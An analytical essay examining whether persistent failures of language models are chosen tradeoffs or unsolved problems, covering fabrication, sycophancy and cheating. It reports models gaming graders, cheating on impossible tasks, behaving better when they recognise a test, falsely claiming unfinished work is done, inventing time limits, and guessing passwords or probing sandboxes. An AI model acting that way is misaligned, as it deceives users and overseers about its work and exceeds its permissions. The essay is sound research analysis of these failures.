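Most of the findings had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication. This is one reason to be careful with long lists of AI failures, since many entries describe models that hardly anyone still uses. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the study, cites an April 2026 paper that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

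The results by topic are mildly encouraging for anyone who expects alignment failures to be hard to remove. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, which is nearly the same proportion. If dishonesty were much harder to remove than reasoning errors, we might expect a gap, although one could easily go undetected in samples this small. Findings about models acting as judges, reviewers and raters were not much more durable, with three of ten persisting or strengthening.

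### Whether the survivors look like tradeoffs

If the tradeoff explanation is right, failures that benefit developers should outlast failures that don't. Some of the results fit this prediction. No customer wants a model that miscounts letters or loses facts in a long document, and those failures disappeared. But models became more inclined to match their praise to the user's preference, for example by admiring a poem more because the user has said they like it. That has an obvious appeal for a company that wants people to come back.

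Models have largely stopped one form of sycophancy, abandoning correct answers when challenged, but they still praise users' work too much. Both behaviours please the user, but abandoning a correct answer makes the model wrong, while overpraising a poem doesn't lower its score on any accuracy test. A developer who wanted models to be both popular and accurate would remove the first behaviour and keep the excessive praise.

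A rival explanation fits just as well. When a question has a known correct answer, developers can detect when a model abandons it and train against that, but they have no comparable way to check how good a poem is. On this account, excessive praise persists because developers don't know how to measure the excess, which would make it a technical problem, though perhaps a modest one. Queen and Zou describe the behaviours that remain as mostly matters of preference and judgement, which fits this explanation at least as well as the commercial one.

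The other two findings that strengthened are hard to explain as tradeoffs. A company doesn't obviously gain anything when a model asked for a random number favours some numbers over others, or when a model acting as a judge prefers its own writing. These look like either by-products of training that nobody has prioritised removing, which would put them at a dominated point, or effects that nobody knows how to remove. The findings that weakened are also mixed. Resistance to prompts that defeat safeguards plausibly does involve a tradeoff, since a warier model will refuse more innocent requests. But the group also includes the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A, and developers gain nothing from that failure.

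So the failures that persisted look somewhat more like tradeoffs than those that vanished, with clear exceptions. But persistence alone doesn't show whether a failure is a chosen tradeoff or an unsolved problem. A failure can persist because developers accept it in exchange for something they want, because they have neglected it, or because they have been unable to fix it, and the trend line looks the same in all three cases.

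Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, so developers had heard of these failures. When one disappears, developers may have removed its cause, or they may have trained the model on examples much like those in the famous paper.

### Whether the fix carries over

You can tell a chosen tradeoff from an unsolved problem by testing the model on something slightly different. Parikh did this by having models choose between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. The user either asked neutrally or added "right?" to seek agreement. Older models agreed more often when the user added "right?", but the effect reversed over successive generations in every model family. It went from 7 points more agreement to 32 points less among Claude models, and from 4 more to 28 less among OpenAI's GPT models.

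Then Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?". All 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Parikh notes that "maybe?" also softens the claim, which would make agreement more reasonable, so not all of the increase is sycophancy. But the newer models had apparently learned to resist a confident user without learning to ignore how the user sounds. Even the improvement on "right?" is odd, because a model with a settled view would give the same answer whatever the tag. A model that agrees 32 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question is still responding to the user's tone. By Reiter's reasoning, a flaw in all 45 models might mark a limit of the technology. A more ordinary explanation is that developers had trained against one form of flattery and not the other.

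Cheating shows a similar pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments built to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in about 10% of runs overall and almost never in most environments, compared with about 30% of runs for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Gray Swan measured both models at 4.1%, so the rate depends as much on the test as on the model. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, and the rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

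Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws in a grader on a genuine programming task. After a couple of days' work, peralice tentatively thinks that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that its big improvement is limited to set-ups it can recognise as tests. If that is correct, Anthropic's fix is much less effective than the headline rate implies, and nobody could say that Anthropic has a cure for cheating and is choosing not to use it.

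Working with other agents can also undo good behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on teams of agents, using more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. When these agents moved on to a new problem, with no record of anyone else's work to copy, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. A developer who tested agents only on their own would have seriously underestimated how much cheating remained.

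When a fix fails to carry over to new situations, that counts against premise 1, because the developer knew how to remove only some instances of the failure. A fix that does carry over supports premise 1, but only for the situations tested. A model that behaves well in every situation its testers thought of may still misbehave in others, and if it can tell when it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will not help much.

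### What a tradeoff explanation has to predict

Someone can call any failure a tradeoff after it has happened. If the failure goes away, they can say the developer finally decided to make the sacrifice needed to fix it. If it stays, they can say the developer decided not to, and if it shrinks by half, that the developer made half the sacrifice. Because the explanation fits all these outcomes equally well, none of them supports it.

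The opposite view can become just as difficult to test. Someone who is sure alignment is hard can dismiss each fix as superficial and say that each failure that disappears was never part of the real problem.

Anyone offering a tradeoff explanation can avoid the objection only by stating, before the results are in, what the developer gains in exchange and how to measure it. "Usefulness" is too vague, since almost any new release will be more useful in some way. For the model that read twenty-five of forty contracts and reported that all were in order, someone might propose that such overselling persists because customers give higher ratings to confident reports. This explanation predicts that both overselling and ratings will fall if the developer rewards accurate reports instead of high ratings. If the developer makes that change and the model still claims to have read all forty contracts,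 the explanation was wrong.

A tradeoff explanation should also predict which products fail more. If ratings cause overselling, it should be worse in products whose makers depend on ratings than in equally capable products for users such as auditors, who check the work and get angry when it is oversold. If somebody had predicted in 2023 that flattering praise would outlast giving in to users on matters of fact, because only the praise helps sell the product, Queen and Zou's results would now be decent evidence for the tradeoff explanation. They support it much less when the explanation is fitted to them afterward.

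The most telling prediction is that a developer can reverse a chosen tradeoff quickly. A developer that already has a remedy can use it as soon as its priorities change, perhaps after a scandal, a fine or the loss of a large customer, while one that lacks a remedy has to do research first, which rarely keeps to a timetable. Speed alone is not enough evidence, since a developer can patch a single embarrassing example in an afternoon. But if the failure drops within weeks, including on tasks nobody had complained about, and the benefit it was traded for shrinks by the predicted amount, it would be very hard to maintain that the developer had not known how to fix it.

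## Fabrication: guessing or admitting ignorance

Fabrication best fits the tradeoff explanation because a model can nearly always admit ignorance instead of guessing, and the right answers it loses by doing so are easy to count.

The best-known account is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The paper explains why training on prediction produces answers like these and why later training doesn't get rid of them.

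### Why prediction produces falsehoods

A base model trained on thousands of sentences about when people were born learns that a date follows words like "was born on". But if one man's birthday never appeared in the training text, the other sentences don't help the model predict it. The model spreads its probability over many dates and outputs one of them, probably a wrong one.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff (one divided by the number of possible errors). They prove that

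error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last two terms are usually small. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the fraction is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pre-training keeps this gap small, because a model with a large gap could predict better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

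The inequality holds because a model can misclassify a statement in two ways, and both lead it to write falsehoods. If it classifies a falsehood as true, it gives that falsehood a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. If it classifies a truth as false, it gives that truth too little probability. In a calibrated model, the missing probability goes to other statements below the cutoff, nearly all of which are false.

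The theory also gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. A base model's error rate should be at least about the share of these facts that appear exactly once in its training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird she sees will be a new species to her. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those appear many times in training text.

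Other errors come from a poor model. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard for them to count letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out first and gets it right. Invented citations may also come from a poor model, since most published works are mentioned many times. Such citations declined in Queen and Zou's survey, as one would expect if better models make fewer of these errors.

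The theorem does not make fabrication inevitable, because it covers only models that closely match their training text. A program that answered arithmetic problems and a fixed list of questions, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never fabricate. It would also be nearly useless as an assistant, which puts it at one extreme of the tradeoff between usefulness and avoiding fabrication. Developers can use later training to move a model some way towards that extreme.

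### Why grading rewards a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. So a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing false statements.

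Fabrication is harder to remove than the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can remove that habit by adding one test, because dropping the word barely affects the model's other scores. Admitting ignorance instead of guessing, however, lowers the score on almost every major benchmark. Overusing "Certainly", unlike fabrication, is therefore close to a dominated point, meaning a developer can improve on it and lose almost nothing elsewhere.

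The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so the model gains by answering only when its confidence, p, exceeds t. A one-point penalty for a wrong answer sets the threshold at 50%, a three-point penalty at 75% and a nine-point penalty at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

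In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model is 95% confident in each of 60 answers and 20% confident in each of the other 40. These figures are accurate, so on average it would get 57 of the first group right and 8 of the second.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Blank | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 30 |
| Answer only when more than 50% confident | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 |

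The guessing policy scores higher on accuracy, but the cautious policy scores higher when each wrong answer loses a point. The cautious policy gives up 8 right answers to avoid 32 wrong ones. The two policies tie when the penalty is a quarter of a point, which matches the rule for answers with 20% confidence (0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25).

Premise 2 of the tradeoff argument, that developers would have chosen much the same point whether alignment is easy or hard, seems fairly likely to hold here. The usual scoring rewards guessing equally in both cases, whatever makes developers care about leaderboards. Premise 1 needs more support. The benchmarks show what the scoring rewards, but not that any developer decided to keep a model guessing to raise its score. Kalai and colleagues don't trace a particular model's fabrications to such a decision.

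### What caution costs in practice

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of its research, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about a twenty-fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

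The two models may also differ in what they know, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of caution. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later came much closer in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by running both models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first as they were and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
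|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The instruction hardly affected o4-mini, which was already guessing. GPT-5-mini, with its weights unchanged, went from declining most questions to declining almost none, and then slightly outscored o4-mini. By default, GPT-5-mini gives up about one right answer for every ten wrong ones it avoids. OpenAI had therefore found a way to make a small model far more cautious and shipped it, even though the usual scoring favoured the older model.

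In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures below follow from the accuracy and one-point-penalty scores they report.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
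|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It needs no new science, but it requires running the model three times instead of once. It also lowered all four accuracy scores, which would put a developer off. These results are good evidence that a known adjustment reduces fabrication and that its drawbacks can be measured.

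### Fabrication in the models of late 2026

The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. It asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each wrong answer carries a one-point penalty, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the original study, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

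Scores have risen a great deal since then. The best score was 33 on a later edition of *AA-Omniscience* that included GPT-5.5, and it is 54 on *v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. The table shows how often three of the models were right and wrong, calculated by combining the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Blank or partly right | Net score |
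|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (earlier, easier questions) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon resemble the two policies in the invented test. Claude gives more right answers and Gemini gives far fewer wrong ones, so which is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They tie when the penalty is about half a point, and Gemini is the better choice when it is larger.

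Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Argon may be more cautious than Carbon, or may simply know less. A buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would not learn how many questions Argon answered correctly.

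The tradeoff remains, but it has become much less severe within about a year. On the edition with GPT-5.5, no model got more than 57% right. Carbon got slightly more than that right on harder questions, and about 5% wrong. Greater caution alone could not have achieved this, because it reduces right answers as well as wrong ones. Developers have evidently improved what models know, how well they recognise what they don't know, or both.

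### When confidence is wrong

In the invented test, the model's confidence was accurate. Suppose instead that it is 80% confident of its answers to the 40 hard questions and still gets only 20% of them right. A 50% threshold now has no effect, and the model gives all 35 wrong answers. A developer who noticed this could raise the threshold to 90% and restore the good result. But if the model is 95% confident about every question, no threshold can separate the hard questions from the rest, so the developer must let it answer everything or nothing.

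So the adjustment depends on the model's ability to tell a sound answer from a poor one, which no choice of threshold can supply. Even the cautious GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. With penalties of three and nine points, the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested all scored below zero, although the questions stated the scoring rule. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. The check for agreement between two answers has a similar limit, because it can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times.

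OpenAI argues that it can be easier for a model to know its limits than to know the answers. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori. But the problem doesn't go away as models learn more, since a model that knows some Māori has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

The most direct challenge to the proposed remedy comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which gave twelve versions of four small, openly available models the same questions with different stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, and with it the penalty for a wrong answer, should have made the models abstain more often, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

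The models barely did better when Moon removed the need to judge their own confidence by showing them one of their answers and the probability that it was correct. The threshold still had almost no effect on whether they abstained. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion weights, also abstained at nearly the same rate as the threshold rose. The leading models in the 2026 experiment did respond to the threshold, so this may be a weakness of smaller models rather than of the whole approach.

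A developer can apply the rule outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. He converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and let the answer through only if the probability met a threshold. A 50% threshold let through 46% of answers, of which 71% were right, while the "I abstain" line had let through only 7%. The outside threshold gave much finer control, but it used the answers to the test questions themselves.

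The method was less reliable when Moon set the conversion on one collection of trivia questions and used it on another. On the second collection, which ranged from famous subjects to obscure ones, the 75% threshold let through so many wrong answers that the models would have scored better by not answering. When the collections were swapped, the threshold was too strict. A developer can check a model's confidence only on questions with known answers, and users often ask about something else.

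Training the rule into a model also gave mixed results. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, it answered about 1% of questions, but when he added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A second model did better, and one small set of training runs can't show that the method will fail elsewhere. The runs do show that researchers testing abstention can easily mistake a model's reaction to wording for a judgement about risk.

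### A story about alignment?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander accepts most of the guessing account and draws a less comfortable conclusion from it. He compares a fabricating model to a schoolchild who fills in "C" when he doesn't know the answer. Most children would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay on the off chance that it was right, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model. Training initially produces a model that guesses all the time, and companies then reduce the guessing to what he calls "acceptable" levels before release.

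So far this is a tradeoff explanation, but Alexander also calls fabrication "a story about alignment", because training rewards successful guesses while people want useful advice, and nobody has worked out how to make the two match. He says researchers who look inside a fabricating model find activity associated with deception. He takes this activity to mean that the model internally represents its guess as unlikely to be right, though he doesn't quite call fabrication lying, since the model has no better answer to give.

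His description of training is slightly off, because pre-training penalises a confident wrong prediction more heavily than a hesitant one, while benchmark scoring treats all wrong answers alike. He is right, however, that fabrication is a failure of alignment as well as a gap in knowledge, since the model doesn't give the honest advice the developer wants. If he is also right that the model represents its own uncertainty internally, this supports the tradeoff explanation, because the model already has the information needed for a better answer and the developer only has to get the model to use it.

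For short questions with known answers, then, reducing fabrication looks technically easy. Developers have several methods that work, often with only a modest loss of right answers, and ordinary progress has been shrinking that loss. The fabrication that remains on such questions is therefore weak evidence that alignment is hard. It is harder to make models reliable on unfamiliar questions without making them decline too many, because they would have to detect the limits of their knowledge better than current methods reliably allow. How much harder is unclear, but if developers can't yet do this, the failure can't be explained as a tradeoff they chose.

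Fabrication is also an unusually easy case. A model can safely reply "I don't know" to almost any question, but a model asked to finish a piece of software has no option that simple. It can report that it failed, but only if it recognises the failure. More importantly, every penalty in this section depends on a grader who has the right answer. If a model rigs a test and the grader trusts the result, the model gets full marks however large the penalty for wrong answers is.

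## Cheating and overselling on work that is hard to check

When a model spends hours on a large programming or research job, it hands over the work with a written account of what it did. The user may read only the account, since checking the work properly could take an expert most of a day. A false claim in the account is much harder to catch than a wrong birthday, and also harder to explain as something the developer chose.

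The fullest description of the problem comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, writing in April 2026. He had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on large, difficult, loosely specified jobs. He often left them running alone for long periods, with one copy planning the job and handing pieces of it to other copies. His account is one expert's experience of unusually demanding work, supplemented by what other people told him. He expects anyone who works closely with a model on ordinary software to see much less of this behaviour.

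### Unfinished work with tick marks

Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large jobs undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially those that were hard to check with a program. In its reports, it listed at length what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and played down or omitted the rest.

In one case, Greenblatt asked the model to restructure a program so that it could handle interruptions. The model added new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it answered no.

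In a similar case, a model setting up new computers ran a script that failed with error messages, then told Greenblatt the job was done. Another model wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but included one of the intermediate answers in the question. It showed him a neat sample without mentioning this flaw, then pointed it out as soon as he asked if there were any issues. A third merged several attempts at a task without flagging that one had got its high score by blatantly cheating, and he wasted time refining the result.

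Opus 4.6 left fewer jobs badly incomplete than its predecessor, which Greenblatt attributes mainly to a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) five times the size. But he saw it cheat much more, including well over half the time on some kinds of task. He had started giving models harder tasks around then, so he can't say how much of the increase came from the model. Cheating was especially common when it resembled a legitimate step. Someone developing a software attack, for example, may reasonably simulate part of the target while working on the rest. The model sometimes did this and then presented a mostly simulated result as a full success.

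Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training rather than from a coherent hidden goal.

### Checklists and reviewers

One test of a tradeoff explanation is whether a known adjustment reduces the failure, and what it makes worse. Greenblatt tried many adjustments. Instructions to be thorough did little, because the model often did not follow them. A checklist to complete before stopping helped somewhat, and having a second copy of the model review the work helped more. But when the reviewer found something missing, the model would cite time limits that did not exist.

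Greenblatt then added a program that kept the model working until it promised that it had finished the task and the whole checklist. The model sometimes promised this when it was false. Greenblatt describes that as clearly a lie, which is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that he had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and with obvious intent.

Fixing one loophole tended to expose another. If Greenblatt gave the model a budget, it used that as a reason to stop early. If he told it to fix problems, it sometimes recorded them as future work instead. His final arrangement mostly solved the problem, but it made the work slower and more bloated. For Opus 4.6, the most thorough checklist did more harm than good, because the model spent too long on unproductive checks. Without that checklist, the model skipped parts of the job. Greenblatt knew of no prompt that reliably produced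 something in between, so he settled for a lighter checklist with separate reviews.

Where the problems were worst, he estimates that measures he tailored to them resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one. He thinks a general-purpose version would have worked less well.

The reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. Their ratings could also be a poor measure of progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. People can be misled too. When an automated grader marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first suspected that the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code.

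Some of this failure involves a tradeoff between complete work and fast work, but neither a lighter nor a heavier checklist removed the rest. Anthropic may have better options because it can also change the training.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

Impossible tasks make cheating much easier to identify, because a model that appears to succeed must have cheated. They also remove the most obvious tradeoff, because an honest model can only report that it failed and loses no real success by refusing to cheat.

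Greenblatt was alarmed that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when told clearly not to. He said earlier models were similar. But *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives a considerably higher figure for Opus 4.6.

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
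| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a desktop computer, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a desktop computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The cheating rate on coding tasks with the instruction fell by almost half, which is real progress. But it is still odd that a model clearly told not to cheat does so one time in five, with nothing legitimate to gain. For Opus 4.6, the instruction seems to have increased cheating on the desktop tasks, as it did for four of the models that Kouremetis tested.

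Later evidence is less direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its main behavioural audit, and says models sometimes respond to such tasks by looking for holes in the sandbox, the sealed-off computer they work in. In a related test, Anthropic put a login screen in front of a task and gave the model no password. Every Claude model it tested tried to get credentials in every run, typically by guessing common passwords, and Mythos 5.1 attempted something more drastic in about 20% of runs. The matching figure Greenblatt cited is for a different behaviour, so neither number supports the other.

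If a tradeoff explains why models cheat on impossible tasks, it must arise in training. Perhaps the persistence that makes a model cheat on an impossible task also helps it solve very difficult ones, so developers can't easily reduce the cheating without losing some of that ability.

### What happens when the grader can't tell

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is the way developers grade hard-to-check work during training. If the grader rewards work that looks successful, training strengthens whatever makes it look that way, including leaving out the awkward parts.

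Suppose a model has done most of a job, and an honest report earns 6 points (the numbers here are invented). A report that claims the whole job is done earns 9 points if the grader believes it and 2 if the grader spots the missing work. If the grader spots it with probability q, overselling earns 9 − 7q points on average, which is more than 6 whenever q is below about 43%. A grader who spots missing work less often than that will train the model to oversell, even though nobody wants that.

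A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing, so a penalty for dishonest reports might discourage overselling. But graders also make false accusations. Say that a report judged dishonest now loses P points, and that the grader wrongly condemns an honest report with probability f. Overselling earns 9(1 − q) − Pq on average, and honesty earns 6(1 − f) − Pf, so overselling still pays whenever

3 > 9q − 6f + P(q − f)

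The last term shows that the penalty works only to the extent that the grader condemns oversold reports more often than honest ones (q > f).

| Oversold reports caught (q) | Honest reports condemned (f) | Penalty needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | more than 2.4 points |
| 10% | 9% | more than 264 points |
| 10% | 10% | no penalty is enough |

The first grader is not very good, but a small penalty is still enough to remove the advantage of overselling. The second would need a penalty so large that the average honest report would score about −18. With the third, the penalty falls equally on honest and oversold reports, so overselling keeps its advantage however large the penalty is.

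A developer can pay for better grading on many kinds of work. If training required 200,000 graded attempts and an expert needed five hours to check each one, the checking would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. At $150 an hour, it would cost $150 million. These figures are also invented, but they describe a developer that knows the remedy and its very high price. If the developer declined to pay, premise 1 of the tradeoff argument would hold.

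Other work can't be graded reliably by any known method, however much the developer spends. Experts who have read everything may still disagree about whether a research plan is sound, and hiring more of them may only produce more disagreement. The developer has no acceptable setting to choose until someone finds a new way to judge the work, so recurring failures here are stronger evidence of technical difficulty.

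### Lack of ability, or plain inconsistency

The models may have been bad at the work rather than misaligned. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples he can't tell how much was misalignment and how much was inability. For instance, a model that relaxes a difficult requirement without saying so may not have understood why the requirement mattered. The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 also fits this explanation if it came mostly from a larger context window.

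The best evidence against it is how readily the models admitted the problem. A model that says it skipped half the job as soon as someone asks presumably had the information to say so earlier. But the question itself can hint that something is wrong, which weakens this evidence. Greenblatt once asked a model to review something that had no flaw, and it repeatedly asked him what issue he was hinting at. This objection doesn't apply to the setup script, because the model had already received the error messages when it reported success.

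A different possibility is that models fail erratically, without their errors serving any purpose. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is error that changes. A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilograms too heavy has only bias. One that reads 3 kilograms too heavy half the time and 3 kilograms too light the other half has only variance. Both have an average squared error of 9, but "incoherence", the share of that error that comes from variance, is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

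The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice exams, coding tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were equally or less consistent. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

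These results predict erratic failure on long, difficult jobs like Greenblatt's, and many of the mistakes in the work may well have been erratic, or high in variance in the study's terms. But the mistakes in the models' reports on that work nearly always made it look better, which the study would call high bias. An erratic model would sometimes finish a job and report that it had failed, or volunteer doubts about work that was fine. Greenblatt says he virtually never saw a model express doubt about whether it had done a good job.

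The study can't settle the matter, because measuring bias requires a known right answer and overselling is worst on tasks without one. Hägele and colleagues conclude that incoherence is a reason to give reward hacking relatively more attention, since a model that is unlikely to pursue a goal of its own coherently may still pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

### Habits that training could change

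The most hopeful account traces cheating to faults in the training tasks. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, by 1a3orn, points out that a human engineer who ran out of legitimate ideas would tell the manager. But many training tasks may have no simulated user to tell, in which case the model is never rewarded for admitting defeat but is occasionally rewarded for carrying on.

Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist, but a model discovers a missing file almost immediately. If it never trains on tasks that prove impossible only after a very long effort, it may learn to admit defeat early or not at all. Different task suppliers may also disagree about when a model should stop and ask. Without a consistent rule to learn, the model's safest habit is to carry on regardless. 1a3orn thinks this is likely but has no direct evidence that the simulated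 users are inconsistent enough to cause it.

The essay's other main suggestion is that training could strengthen a pattern of activity inside a model that resembles desperation. Researchers at Anthropic found that this pattern appears when the model keeps failing at a seemingly impossible task, and that it makes cheating more likely. Developers prefer to train on tasks that a model usually fails, because those teach it the most, so the pattern may be present in much of the training. It may be present even when the model eventually succeeds honestly, and rewarding the success could then strengthen it.

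An experiment that 1a3orn describes makes this more plausible. Researchers told a model that it could write code just to satisfy faulty tests, then collected its solutions and discarded any that did this. They trained a model on the remaining honest solutions, without giving it the same permission. After this training, the model cheated far more often, presumably because the written reasoning behind those solutions still showed some inclination to cheat. So even a grader that catches every cheat may not prevent training from making a model cheat more.

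If desperation is the problem, developers could train on tasks that models solve more often. This wouldn't require a new discovery, but the models would probably learn less from each task and might give up too soon on difficult work. This would be a real tradeoff, and a developer competing on its models' abilities could easily decide against it.

Even careful people write faulty tasks. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, its set of difficult math problems, although expert mathematicians had reviewed them. OpenAI audited part of a well-known coding benchmark and found that 18.8% of the audited tasks tested for features their descriptions never mentioned. Nobody designed either set for training, but a model trained on tasks like these could earn the reward only by guessing what the grader would accept or by bypassing the grader. 1a3orn bets that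 a small team with a fair sample of a company's training tasks could probably work out within a month or two why its models misbehave.

Anthropic has since run something close to that test. While training Mythos 5.1, it noticed that some tasks rewarded models for guessing passwords. It then audited all its computer-use training environments and found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. It withdrew those environments from future training until it could improve them. Anthropic had missed the faults because it had checked the tasks with older models that couldn't find the tricks, and hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving its methods. Fixing these faults didn't require a scientific breakthrough. More careful checking would have reduced the cheating, so a good part of it was at a dominated point.

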